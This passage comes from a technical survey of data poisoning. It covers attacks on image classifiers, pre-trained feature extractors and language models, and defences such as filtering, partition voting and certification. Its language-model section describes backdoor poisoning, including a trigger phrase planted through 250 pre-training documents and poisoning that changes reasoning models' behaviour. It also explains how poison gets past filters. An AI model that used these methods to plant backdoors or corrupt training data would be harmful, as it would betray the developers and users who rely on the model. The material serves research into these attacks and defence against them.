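A second explanation is that a network has enough capacity to fit the poisoned points separately, without changing its predictions for ordinary images. A small change to the game with ten numbers shows how this could work. Suppose all ten clean numbers equal 1 and the attacker adds −5. Each example now also has an input s, which is 0 for the clean numbers. The attacker can set s to 0 or 1 for the poison.

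A learner with one weight predicts the average of the eleven numbers, 5/11, whatever the value of s. A learner with two weights predicts a + b·s. If the attacker chooses s = 1, this learner can fit all eleven numbers exactly by setting a = 1 and b = −6. It still predicts 1 for new clean examples, where s = 0, so the poison does no harm. If the attacker chooses s = 0, the second weight has no effect and the prediction is again 5/11.

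The extra weight therefore protects the learner only if the poison's inputs differ from those of clean data. A network has many weights it can use to make such distinctions. The three-layer network has about 1.2 million and trained on 43,260 images at ε = 3%, while logistic regression has 7,850. The transfer results also fit this explanation. The poison made against logistic regression was visibly distorted, so a network could learn to treat it differently from ordinary digits, and the two networks lost only 0.12 and 0.27 points. The poison that did harm the networks looked almost the same as clean data.

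But this similarity may reflect the limits of the generator, as Lu and colleagues suggest. The accuracy drops they report can't show which explanation is right, because test accuracy doesn't measure how well a network fitted the poisoned points. A direct test would measure the loss on those points after training and compare networks that differ only in width, whereas the three MNIST models differ in size, architecture and clean accuracy.

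The CIFAR-10 results suggest that more capacity does not always make a network more robust. The much deeper ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the small convolutional network under both total gradient descent ascent (5.54 points versus 4.29) and MetaPoison. The difference is larger relative to each network's errors without poisoning, because total gradient descent ascent doubled ResNet-18's errors but raised the small network's by only 14%. Label flips, however, did less damage to ResNet-18 than to the small network.

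### Tolerance of wrong labels

Lu and colleagues see their label-flip results as further evidence that neural networks tolerate large amounts of label noise, and cite a 2017 paper by Rolnick and colleagues for the same observation. Even at ε = 100%, the flips lowered the two networks' accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Lu and colleagues' stated label-flipping rule can't have produced this result. It would give eight of the ten digits two equally common labels, and a network that guessed between them would misclassify about half the images of those digits, losing about 40 percentage points of accuracy. Either the wrong labels were assigned at random, as in the general description in the paper's appendix, or the experiment differed from the description in some other way.

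If the wrong labels were scattered, the right label would still be the most common one for every digit, so the network could be accurate without fitting the poison. The flipped images are copies of training images, so if the attacker copies each image once, every image appears once with its right label and once with a wrong one, and no model can fit both. A network that only memorised the images would be undecided between the two labels. But similar images have different wrong labels, and these largely cancel out when the network learns what all the 3s have in common.

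This also suggests why logistic regression does worse. With random flips at ε = 100%, the best prediction for any image gives the right label only about 50% confidence. A flexible network can come close to this for every image, typical or odd. A linear model's confidence has to grow with distance from the boundary, so it can't be equally low for every image. The model's best fit is therefore a compromise, which can move the boundary.

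Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, found a similar contrast without a neural network, between two linear models and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees and can draw very irregular boundaries. They gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and added no new ones, so these percentages are the poisoned share λ. The second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The last three columns give the accuracy drops in percentage points.

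| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | λ = 5% | λ = 10% | λ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

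On Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression and the random forest were almost equally accurate before the attack, so clean accuracy can't explain why their accuracy fell by different amounts. Neural networks don't seem to be the only flexible models that tolerate random wrong labels.

The study used only 8,000 training images, 2,000 test images and one random seed. The random forest's drop in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST got smaller as the poison increased, which suggests that chance accounts for a few tenths of a point. The small training set may also have made logistic regression unusually vulnerable, because the model had nearly as many weights as there were images and could partly fit individual wrong labels.

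Neural networks' tolerance of label noise can't directly explain why they resist the strongest attacks on them, total gradient descent ascent and gradient canceling, because these attacks keep the correct labels and change only the images. The poisoned points also don't cancel out the way random labels do, because the attacker optimises them together.

Attacks such as improved min-max usually took their targets from models trained on flipped labels. A network trained that way was almost as accurate as the clean one, which indirectly protected networks from these attacks.

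### The share of clean data

Clean data protect neural networks. When error-minimising noise was added to four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet-18's accuracy was still above 86%, and it collapsed only when no clean images remained. But at a given ε, linear models have the same share of clean data, so clean data could make networks more robust than linear models only if networks made better use of them.

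If they did, their accuracy drops should grow faster than those of logistic regression as the clean share fell. On MNIST, this happened with one attack but not the other. When ε rose from 3% to 100%, and the clean share fell from 97% to 50%, the drops from total gradient descent ascent grew 3.2-fold for logistic regression, 3.7-fold for the three-layer network and 4.3-fold for the convolutional network. With gradient canceling, the drop grew 2.9-fold for logistic regression but only 2.0-fold and 2.5-fold for the networks.

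### How well the model separates the classes

The remaining explanation is that a network separates the classes more widely, so fewer test images lie close enough to a boundary for a small shift to affect them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues found that separation affects how easily linear models are poisoned. They did not study networks, but a network's last layer is a linear model applied to the features that the earlier layers have learned. If those features put the classes further apart than the raw pixels do, the same poison should change fewer predictions.

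A crude calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each test image has a score for how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model misclassifies images with a score below zero. To match the clean error rates, the average score must be 1.43 for logistic regression, 2.06 for the three-layer network and 2.38 for the convolutional network.

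If poison lowers all the scores by the same amount, the 2.79-point drop for logistic regression corresponds to a shift of 0.17. The same shift would lower the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.5 points, because few of its images have scores near zero. Its actual drop of 1.11 points requires a shift of 0.32, and the three-layer network's drop requires about 0.25. On this assumption, total gradient descent ascent shifted the convolutional network's scores almost twice as far as logistic regression's, and the network lost fewer points only because its scores started further from zero.

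Real scores won't follow a bell curve exactly, and poison doesn't affect all images equally, but the calculation shows that separation alone could explain the networks' smaller accuracy drops under this attack. Separation can't explain the label-flip results, which correspond to a shift of 0.10 for logistic regression and about 0.01 or less for the two networks, so the networks' predictions do seem to have moved less under that attack.

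Separation may also explain why the dataset matters so much. Total gradient descent ascent lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points on MNIST and 4.29 on CIFAR-10, where the network's clean accuracy is only 69.44% and many more images must lie near a boundary. This difference between datasets is larger than the difference between logistic regression and the convolutional network on MNIST. But separation doesn't explain why ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 94.95%, lost more accuracy than the small network on CIFAR-10.

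Theoretical work on learning from corrupted data helps little with such questions. Lu dates the field's foundations to 1988, and Lu and colleagues note that many of its results show that robust learning is computationally hard even for very basic problems. Those results mostly concern the worst possible data, while the gap between neural networks and linear models was found on particular datasets. Lu and colleagues compared the two only on MNIST, because they attacked only neural networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

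## Do the findings carry over to pre-trained and large language models?

In the comparisons so far, the learner trained every weight of the model. Many developers now start with a network that someone else has pre-trained on a large collection of images, keep its weights fixed, and train only a new final layer on their own labelled data. The fixed part, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The new layer, the linear head, predicts the class from weighted sums of those features.

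This blurs the line between linear models and neural networks. The finished classifier is a deep network, but the learner's problem is that of a linear model. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, the learner solves

w\* = argmin<sub>w</sub> Σ<sub>clean and poisoned</sub> ℓ(w; f(x), y)

where w now contains only the weights of the head. With the usual losses, this is a convex problem. In his thesis, Lu points out that the theory of the poisoning threshold τ extends to fixed features immediately, with f(x) in place of x. But even an attacker with more poison than τ may fail, because the attacker has to supply images and can't choose the features freely.

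### Two ways to use a fixed network

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much an attacker can lower accuracy by poisoning only the data used to train the linear head, while the extractor stays clean. The attacker knows the training data, the training procedure and the extractor's weights. Knowing the weights is realistic when the developer has downloaded a public extractor.

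The main experiments use extractors from contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning that gives altered versions of the same photograph similar features and different photographs different ones. There are two settings:

- **Same data.** A ResNet-18 learns from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, and the head then trains on the same images with labels. There are 512 features, and clean accuracy is 89.71%.
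- **New domain.** A larger network, ResNet-50, learns from ImageNet, and the head trains on CIFAR-10. There are 2,048 features, and clean accuracy is 93.03%.

(The paper calls the first setting "fine-tuning", which usually means further training of a network's existing weights.)

Lu and colleagues adapted total gradient descent ascent and gradient canceling by keeping the extractor's weights fixed. For gradient canceling, they got the target parameters by applying parameter corruption to the head alone. They ran both attacks with and without limits on the images. The limits keep pixel values within the range of clean images and penalise changes to the original picture.

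The table shows the accuracy drops at ε = 3%, which is 1,500 poisoned images. The last three rows are for a second approach, which starts from the features.

| Attack | Same data (points) | New domain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target into the head | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Total gradient descent ascent, no limits | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| Total gradient descent ascent, with limits | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient canceling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
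| Gradient canceling, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Gradient canceling on the features themselves | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |

Without limits on pixel values, gradient canceling did 81% of the target's damage in the first setting and 90% in the second. But the poisoned images look like noise, and their pixel values are about 100 times as large as those of clean images in the first setting and 290 times in the second, so a simple check on those values would remove them. With limits, the attack lost about nine-tenths of its effect.

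Realistic poison was not much more harmful when the learner's problem was convex. Total gradient descent ascent lowered accuracy by 4.28 points here, compared with 5.54 points in the earlier attack on a ResNet-18 when the learner trained all its weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that valid poison is much harder to make for a fixed extractor than for a network trained end to end. They base this on their 2023 experiments, where limits on the images weakened gradient canceling far less. However, those experiments only clipped the pixel values and did not penalize changes to the picture, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

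### Features that no image produces

In the second approach, the attacker chooses target parameters for the head, uses gradient canceling to find poisoned features that would produce those parameters, and then looks for images with those features.

The second stage worked almost perfectly. If the attacker could insert features directly into the training set, 3% poison would do as much damage as rewriting the head. This agrees with earlier results on linear models, which are easy to steer when the attacker can choose the inputs freely. The attack lost most of its strength in the third stage.

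A set of features may match no image. Suppose an image is a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, and the extractor computes two features, x and x². A linear head accepts any pair of numbers, so the attacker may find that (0.5, 0.9) would do the most harm. But an image with a first feature of 0.5 always has a second feature of 0.25, so no image produces that pair. The closest pair that a real image produces is about (0.84, 0.70), which may affect the head quite differently.

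Real extractors impose many such restrictions. For example, the features of a standard ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, so no image can produce a negative feature. Even when each feature has a plausible value, there may be no image that produces the combination. At ε = 50% in the same-data setting, the poisoned features lay within the range of normal ones and lowered accuracy by 35.62 points, but the images from feature matching lowered it by only 13.56.

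Lu and colleagues tried two ways of turning features back into images. One, decoder inversion, trains a second network to reconstruct an image from its features. A plain decoder produced blurred images, probably because contrastive learning discards details that vary between versions of the same image. They then added connections that pass the decoder intermediate results from the original clean image. This made the images sharp, but the decoder relied mostly on these connections, so much of the poison was lost.

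Feature matching instead adjusts the pixels directly. For each poisoned feature vector z, it starts with the clean training image x₀ whose features are closest, and looks for the image x that minimises

½‖f(x) − z‖² + (β/2)‖x − x₀‖²

The first term brings the features closer to z, and the second keeps the image close to the original. A smaller β gives the attacker more freedom to change the image. In the same-data setting, reducing β from 0.25 (the value in the table) to 0.05 raised the accuracy drop from 6.30 to 14.37 points, but the images then had values 5.5 times the normal range. The algorithm also gives each image the label of its original, which may differ from the label the attacker designed the features for.

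Lu and colleagues find it surprising that inversion is so hard, because tiny changes to an image can change a network's features dramatically. But those changes only have to move the features far in some useful direction, while inversion requires the attacker to match all 512 features at once. The experiments don't rule out that suitable images exist, and a better search might find some.

### Does a new domain make poisoning easier?

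Every attack in the table did more damage in the new domain. The largest difference was for feature matching, but most of it came from 181 of the 1,500 images in the new domain, which had abnormally large pixel values. Removing them reduced the accuracy drop from 21.53 to 7.21 points, which is less than one point larger than the drop in the same-data setting.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the shift between datasets makes the head more vulnerable. But the two settings also differ in network size, number of features and pre-training method. The target parameters were also more harmful in the new domain.

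They then tried other extractors and datasets. A vision transformer was trained on ImageNet, like the ResNet-50, while CLIP's extractor was trained to match pictures with their captions. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. PatchCamelyon has microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which the model must classify as cancerous or not. The table gives accuracy drops at ε = 3%, with abnormal images removed for feature matching.

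| Extractor | Dataset for the head | Clean accuracy (%) | Gradient canceling, with limits | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 98.90 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.90 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50 | PatchCamelyon | 79.12 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The drops for PatchCamelyon are at least twice as large as any of the others. The 2024 paper says this may be due to a drastic domain shift. The abstract of Lu's thesis says more firmly that such shifts can significantly increase vulnerability.

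The evidence for the firmer claim is weak. PatchCamelyon is the only dataset far from ImageNet, and it also had 5,000 images for training the head instead of 50,000, and only two classes. The number of classes may well matter, since the drops in accuracy were smallest with 100 classes and largest with two. The ranking also depends on the measure. Feature matching multiplied the errors by 1.7 on PatchCamelyon, by 2.0 on CIFAR-10 with the same extractor, and by 6.8 with the vision transformer. A fairer test would use the same number of training images and classes in every domain.

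### Noise on every image

A fixed extractor gives the learner considerable protection against unlearnable examples. Lu and colleagues added error-minimising noise, generated separately for each image, to the whole CIFAR-10 training set and compared three ways of training ResNet-18. They took the first row's figures from the original work on this noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | With noise on every image (%) |
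|---|---|---|
| All weights, from a random start | 94.77 | 19.93 |
| All weights, from the pre-trained network | 95.22 | 68.79 |
| Linear head only | 89.71 | 82.16 |

The results with the ImageNet extractor were similar. When all of a network's weights are trained, it can develop features that detect the noise, but a linear head can only use features that the extractor already computes, and the noise probably has a weak effect on most of them. Pre-training helped even when the learner could change all the weights, perhaps because the network already had useful features and was less likely to learn the noise.

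These results hold for one type of noise. An attacker who knows the feature extractor could design noise to change its features, which might produce a larger change. Training only the head also gives clean accuracy more than five points lower than training the whole network.

### Language models trained on bad data

The bi-level problem can keep its form for language models because they are usually trained with the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, here applied to predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The poisoned points are documents in pre-training and question-answer pairs in fine-tuning, when the developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Language models have no single test accuracy, so researchers test them on sets of exam-like questions.

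The 2025 and 2026 studies of general quality mostly measure the effects of wrong or poor training data. Their data are more like label flips than the examples produced by total gradient descent ascent, because nobody optimised them to maximise harm.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-4o on data containing different proportions of incorrect answers. The paper reports that when the poisoned share λ was 10%, technical performance fell dramatically below the original model's. It describes the models as "catastrophically unreliable" when less than half the data was correct.

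Fine-tuning can lower a language model's performance even without poisoned data, so comparing a poisoned model with the original doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the wrong answers. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), five language models did best after fine-tuning on only 240 examples, whatever the type of data, and larger training sets often lowered performance significantly. A fair test of poisoning would compare the poisoned model with a second model fine-tuned on the same number of correct examples.

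*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) looks more closely at errors in worked solutions to mathematical problems. All six types of error lowered accuracy steadily as the share of corrupted solutions grew. An error in the first equation did more damage than one in the last. Examples with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer did the most harm, while those with wrong reasoning and a correct answer did the least. Reinforcement learning afterwards brought accuracy close to that of models trained without corrupted data, whatever the share of corrupted solutions.

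These models seem less tolerant of errors than the image networks that kept almost all their accuracy when half the training set consisted of label-flipped copies, possibly because a long solution can fail at any step. A model that makes a mistake in 5% of steps completes only about 60% of ten-step solutions without one. Wrong answers to questions may also be consistently wrong, so they don't cancel out as random labels do.

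The closest evidence for pre-training comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), which continued the pre-training of four language models on posts from Twitter/X. One version of the experiment used junk, defined by either a post's engagement or the quality of its content, and the control used the same amount of better text. The models trained on junk did worse at reasoning and at using long texts, by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on clean data repaired only part of the damage.

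This is better evidence than a comparison with the original model, because both groups got the same amount of training. But it concerns training on bad text in the last stage, and we can infer little from it about an attacker who controls 3% of a corpus.

### Why 250 documents are enough for a trigger

A much-cited result seems to suggest that large models are extremely easy to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens.

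With 250 poisoned documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

This is a backdoor attack, although Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack. It isn't meant to lower overall accuracy, because their attacker wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. In their later experiments, "clean accuracy" means the share of prompts without the trigger for which the model doesn't switch language, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers questions.

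The number game with two weights shows why a constant amount of poison can be enough for a trigger but not for general damage. The learner predicts a + b·s, and s can now stand for the trigger, which appears only in the poison. One poisoned example is enough to set b, however many clean examples there are, because clean examples don't affect b.

To lower accuracy in general, the attacker has to change a, and every clean example counteracts that change. Moving the estimate from 1 to 0 took two copies of −5 with ten clean numbers, and it takes 200 with 1,000 clean numbers. The same is true of the gradient-canceling equation, g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0. If the number of poisoned points stays the same while the clean data grow, ε shrinks towards zero, and the magnitude of g(ν) has to grow to compensate. The loss and the limits on valid data determine whether it can.

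A real language model doesn't keep the two weights so neatly apart, but a targeted attack can still change its behaviour without lowering its overall accuracy. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the training data of reasoning models to change their behaviour on a chosen task. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time, while scores on general benchmarks remained stable and above those of the model before training.

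### Has anyone solved the bi-level problem at this scale?

None of the work described here solves the accuracy-degradation problem for a large language model, even approximately. The most capable method, the metagradient of Engstrom and colleagues, differentiates through training for models with up to two billion parameters. They used it to choose better training data for a language model, but their only accuracy-degradation attack was on CIFAR-10.

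The language-model experiment used 270,679 examples from four collections of instructions and answers. Each example had a count, the number of times it appears in training. A count can't change by a small fraction, so the algorithm instead computes how the final loss would respond if one training step gave an example slightly more weight. It then raises the counts of helpful examples and lowers those of harmful ones. Google's Gemma-2B was fine-tuned on the chosen examples by training a small set of added weights. Compared with fine-tuning on all the data, this raised the model's score from 41.2% to 42.5% on one benchmark and from 35.2% to 36.7% on another.

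An attacker could in principle reverse the signs and choose the most harmful examples, but this would only find the worst selection from existing data. Writing new poison is harder because text consists of separate words, and an attacker can't adjust a word slightly the way they can adjust a pixel. Engstrom and colleagues mention poisoning text as a possible future way to stop others from training on it without permission.

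Attacking pre-training also takes a lot of computation. With metagradients, a single update to the poison would take more computation than pre-training the model once. Newer approximations take less, but so far they have been tested only at small scale. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), for example, runs its poisoning experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

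## What can the learner do?

A learner who suspects poisoning can change the inner problem of the game. With a filter, for example, it becomes

w\* ∈ argmin<sub>w</sub> L(F(D<sub>tr</sub> ∪ D<sub>p</sub>), w)

where F keeps only the examples that pass. The attacker still moves first, and an attacker who expects the filter can solve the new problem instead of the old one. Most published tests use poison that ignores the defence, so they tend to show the defence at its best.

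### Filtering out suspicious examples

A filter gives each training example a score for how unusual it is, then discards the highest-scoring share, such as 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues studied five common scores:

- the distance from the average of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages;
- the loss under a model trained on all the data;
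- the distance from the few directions in which most of the data vary;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest other example.

None of the older attacks tested on linear models got past these filters. An attacker who knows the filter can add it to the optimisation as a constraint. The new attacks did this and got past all five filters.

Lu and colleagues tested three filters on MNIST that each removed 3% of the training points. The first used the loss, and the second used influence functions to find the points with the largest estimated effect on the weights. The third, Sever, computes the gradient of the loss for each training example at the trained weights. It finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, discards the examples that stand out along it, and retrains the model.

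The number game shows how Sever can detect poison by its gradient. If the ten clean numbers all equal 1 and the poison is −5, the learner's estimate is 5/11. The gradient is then about −1.1 for each clean number and 10.9 for the poison, so the poison is easy to spot.

They also tested MaxUp, which keeps all the data. It makes several randomly altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy drops at ε = 3%, in percentage points. The total-gradient results are from Lu and colleagues (2022), and the gradient-canceling results are from Lu and colleagues (2023).

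| Attack | Model | No defence | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient descent ascent | Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| | Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| | Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Gradient canceling | Logistic regression | 22.79 | – | 21.99 | 12.81 | 22.59 |
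| | Three-layer network | 6.10 | – | 5.59 | 3.22 | 6.08 |
| | Convolutional network | 9.55 | – | 8.57 | 5.55 | 9.39 |

(The 2023 paper gives the undefended drop for logistic regression as 22.79 points in these tests and 22.97 elsewhere.)

The loss filter restored one correct answer in 10,000 for each network, a gain that chance could produce. The poison is correctly labeled and, for the networks, looks almost the same as clean data, so the trained model probably has a low loss on most of it. MaxUp did no better. Lu and colleagues suggest that it fails partly because the attacker has already anticipated that the learner will retrain.

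Sever was the only one of the four defences with a large effect, and it worked much better against gradient canceling. The reachability equation, g(ν) = −g(μ)/ε, may explain why. It holds at the end of training for any poison, and at ε = 3% it requires the poison's average gradient to be 33 times as long as the clean average. If the poison has done little damage, the clean gradient is close to zero, so the poison's gradient can be small too. A very harmful model has a larger clean gradient, so the poison that produces it should be easier to detect.

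By the same equation, the ratio falls to 10 at ε = 10% and to 1 at ε = 100%, so Sever should do worse as the budget grows, and it did. For the three-layer network, Sever removed 47% of the accuracy drop caused by gradient canceling at ε = 3%, 22% at 10% and 17% at 100%. For logistic regression, it removed 44%, 6% and 3%.

Gradient canceling produces images with abnormal pixel values. The learner can clip these values to the normal range without changing any clean image, and this helped about as much as Sever. Using both defences at ε = 3% reduced the drops in accuracy to 9.66 points for logistic regression, 2.26 for the three-layer network and 4.36 for the convolutional network. All three are still larger than the drops that total gradient descent ascent caused without any defence.

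These tests favour the learner in one respect, because the filters removed 3% of the data to match the 3% the attacker had added. A real learner wouldn't know how much poison was added, so it might remove too little and leave poison in the training set, or remove too much and lose useful clean data.

### Voting among many models

Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into many separate parts, trains a model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding poison doesn't move any clean examples. Each poisoned example can therefore affect only one model.

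Unlike a filter, voting can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples won't change a prediction. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 models classify an image as a 3 and the other 1,000 classify it as a 7. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote, and each changed vote reduces the lead of 1,000 by at most two. The attacker therefore needs at least 500 poisoned examples to change the result, however well chosen they are. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a large enough lead that the attacker's whole budget of poisoned examples can't change the result.

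Lu and colleagues tested the method against gradient canceling at ε = 0.8%, which is 336 poisoned images for 42,000 clean ones. The next table compares the vote with a single model trained on all the data. The last two columns show accuracy under attack, calculated as clean accuracy minus the published drop.

| Model | Parts | Clean, single model (%) | Clean, vote (%) | Poisoned, single model (%) | Poisoned, vote (%) |
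|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,200 | 92.35 | 91.33 | 84.10 | 86.65 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 92.35 | 89.97 | 84.10 | 85.76 |
| Three-layer network | 1,200 | 98.04 | 94.65 | 95.79 | 93.36 |
| Three-layer network | 3,000 | 98.04 | 92.37 | 95.79 | 91.20 |
| Convolutional network | 1,200 | 99.13 | 95.53 | 96.36 | 93.87 |
| Convolutional network | 3,000 | 99.13 | 93.15 | 96.36 | 91.63 |

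The paper describes the defence as generally effective because it reduces the accuracy drop. When the data is split into 3,000 parts, the three-layer network's drop shrinks from 2.25 to 1.17 points. But the split lowers the network's accuracy by 5.67 points before any attack, so under attack the vote is less accurate than a single model. The same is true of the convolutional network. Only logistic regression is more accurate under attack with the defence than without it.

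Dividing the training set lowers accuracy because each model trains on few images. When 42,000 images are divided into 3,000 parts, each model gets about 14, or little more than one per digit. Logistic regression loses less accuracy, perhaps because it benefits less from a large training set.

A learner might still accept this drawback for the guarantee, but the guarantee is weak. With 3,000 parts, the convolutional network's certified accuracy is 50.01%, more than 40 points below its accuracy under the actual attack. The certificate is computed separately for each test image, but an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change many predictions with the same poison. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be well above 50%. It may also be below the measured accuracy, because the attacker designed the poison for a single model and not for a vote.

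*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to language models, including certificates for an agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Splitting the data adds little computation to training, but every answer requires running many models. The defence reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. This doesn't show how well it would protect general accuracy, since when only a few models have learned a trigger, the others can easily outvote them.

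### Penalising large weights

The learner can penalise large weights to limit the effect of any single example, but Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make the learner more vulnerable.

The number game with two weights shows how this happens. When s is 1 only for the poisoned −5, a learner that predicts a + b·s avoids any harm by setting a = 1 and b = −6. Now add a penalty of c·b². The best value of a becomes

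a = (10 − 5k) / (10 + k), where k = c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the prediction for clean examples falls to 0.71. As c grows, the prediction approaches 5/11, its value when the learner has no second weight.

The learner can avoid this by choosing c after the poison arrives. If it tries c = 0 and c = 1 and compares the results on trusted clean numbers, it will choose 0. The penalty's strength is then part of the follower's response, and an attacker who assumes a fixed c will miscalculate the damage. But the learner needs some data that the attacker couldn't touch, and more complicated models have many settings to choose this way.

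### Proofs that cover every attack

The certificate from voting requires the learner to change how it trains, while other certificates come from analysing an existing training procedure. The upper limit from the min-max attack is an early example, but it applies only to a linear model's average loss and can't guarantee any particular prediction.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned the bi-level problem into a single problem that standard software can solve. They used the neural tangent kernel K, which also underlies one of the attacks that alter every training image. With a hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses this kernel:

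f(x<sub>t</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> K(x<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is a test example, y<sub>i</sub> is the label (+1 or −1) of training example x<sub>i</sub>, and α<sub>i</sub> is the importance that training gives to it. The conversion has three steps:

1. Training finds the α values by solving a convex problem, so its KKT conditions can replace the inner problem.
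2. Some of these conditions require one of two quantities to be zero. A yes-or-no variable represents each choice.
3. The products of α and K are still non-linear. The method calculates the lowest and highest value that poison could give each entry of K, and uses these limits instead of the exact entry.

The solver then looks for the poison that pushes f(x<sub>t</sub>) furthest towards the wrong side of zero. If even this poison can't change the sign, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

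The third step makes the certificate conservative, because it allows combinations of kernel values that no real poison could produce. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with an actual attack, the results were close for small changes to the data but not for larger ones.

The main obstacle is the size of the problem. For m labelled training examples in two classes, it has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, 2m of which are yes-or-no choices. The two-class experiments on real data used 20 labelled examples, which gives 541 variables. With 42,000 examples, there would be about 1.8 billion variables, including 84,000 yes-or-no choices.

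Gosch and colleagues therefore tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as research papers or Wikipedia articles. These networks can learn from few labels because they also use information from each item's neighbours. The certificate gave useful guarantees even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled item. The graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignored the links.

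These guarantees don't apply directly to the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the attacker in this game can only make small changes to existing examples, not add new ones. For a network of finite width h, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the bound on the network's difference from the SVM shrinks in proportion to ln h / √h. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces this bound by a factor of only about 16.

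*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) follows ordinary training instead. At each step it calculates a range for each weight that must contain the weight's value whatever the attacker does within the budget, and it carries these ranges into the next step. The resulting limit is always valid, but it can be very loose because the ranges may include weights that no single poisoned dataset would produce.

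*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this looseness by writing the changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver keeps track of the best attack found so far and an upper limit on what any attack could achieve. If that attack reaches the limit, it is provably the worst possible. The upper limit is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time first.

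The experiments covered only linear models on small datasets, with a limit of one hour per problem. On 100 artificial training points, the solver could prove which label flips were worst only when the attacker flipped fewer than six. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to flip six, and the solver also has to compute how each choice changes the trained model.

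Most of the difficulty was in the proof. In a test on 80 flower measurements, improving the formulation lowered the upper limit faster but barely helped the solver find better attacks. A separate local search, which retrained the model on many candidate datasets at once, found strong attacks quickly. Moreira Costa and colleagues saw the same pattern with logistic regression.

In all of these experiments, the earlier step-by-step methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. Their own certificate is exact, but it holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training examples, so a learner who changed the random seed would need a new certificate.

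### Removing poison after training

A learner may discover the poison only after training. In the number game, if the estimate is 5/11 and the learner finds out that −5 was poison, it can repair the estimate by multiplying it by 11, subtracting −5 and dividing by 10, which gives exactly 1. A neural network has no such formula, so the reliable repair is to delete the poisoned points and retrain from scratch.

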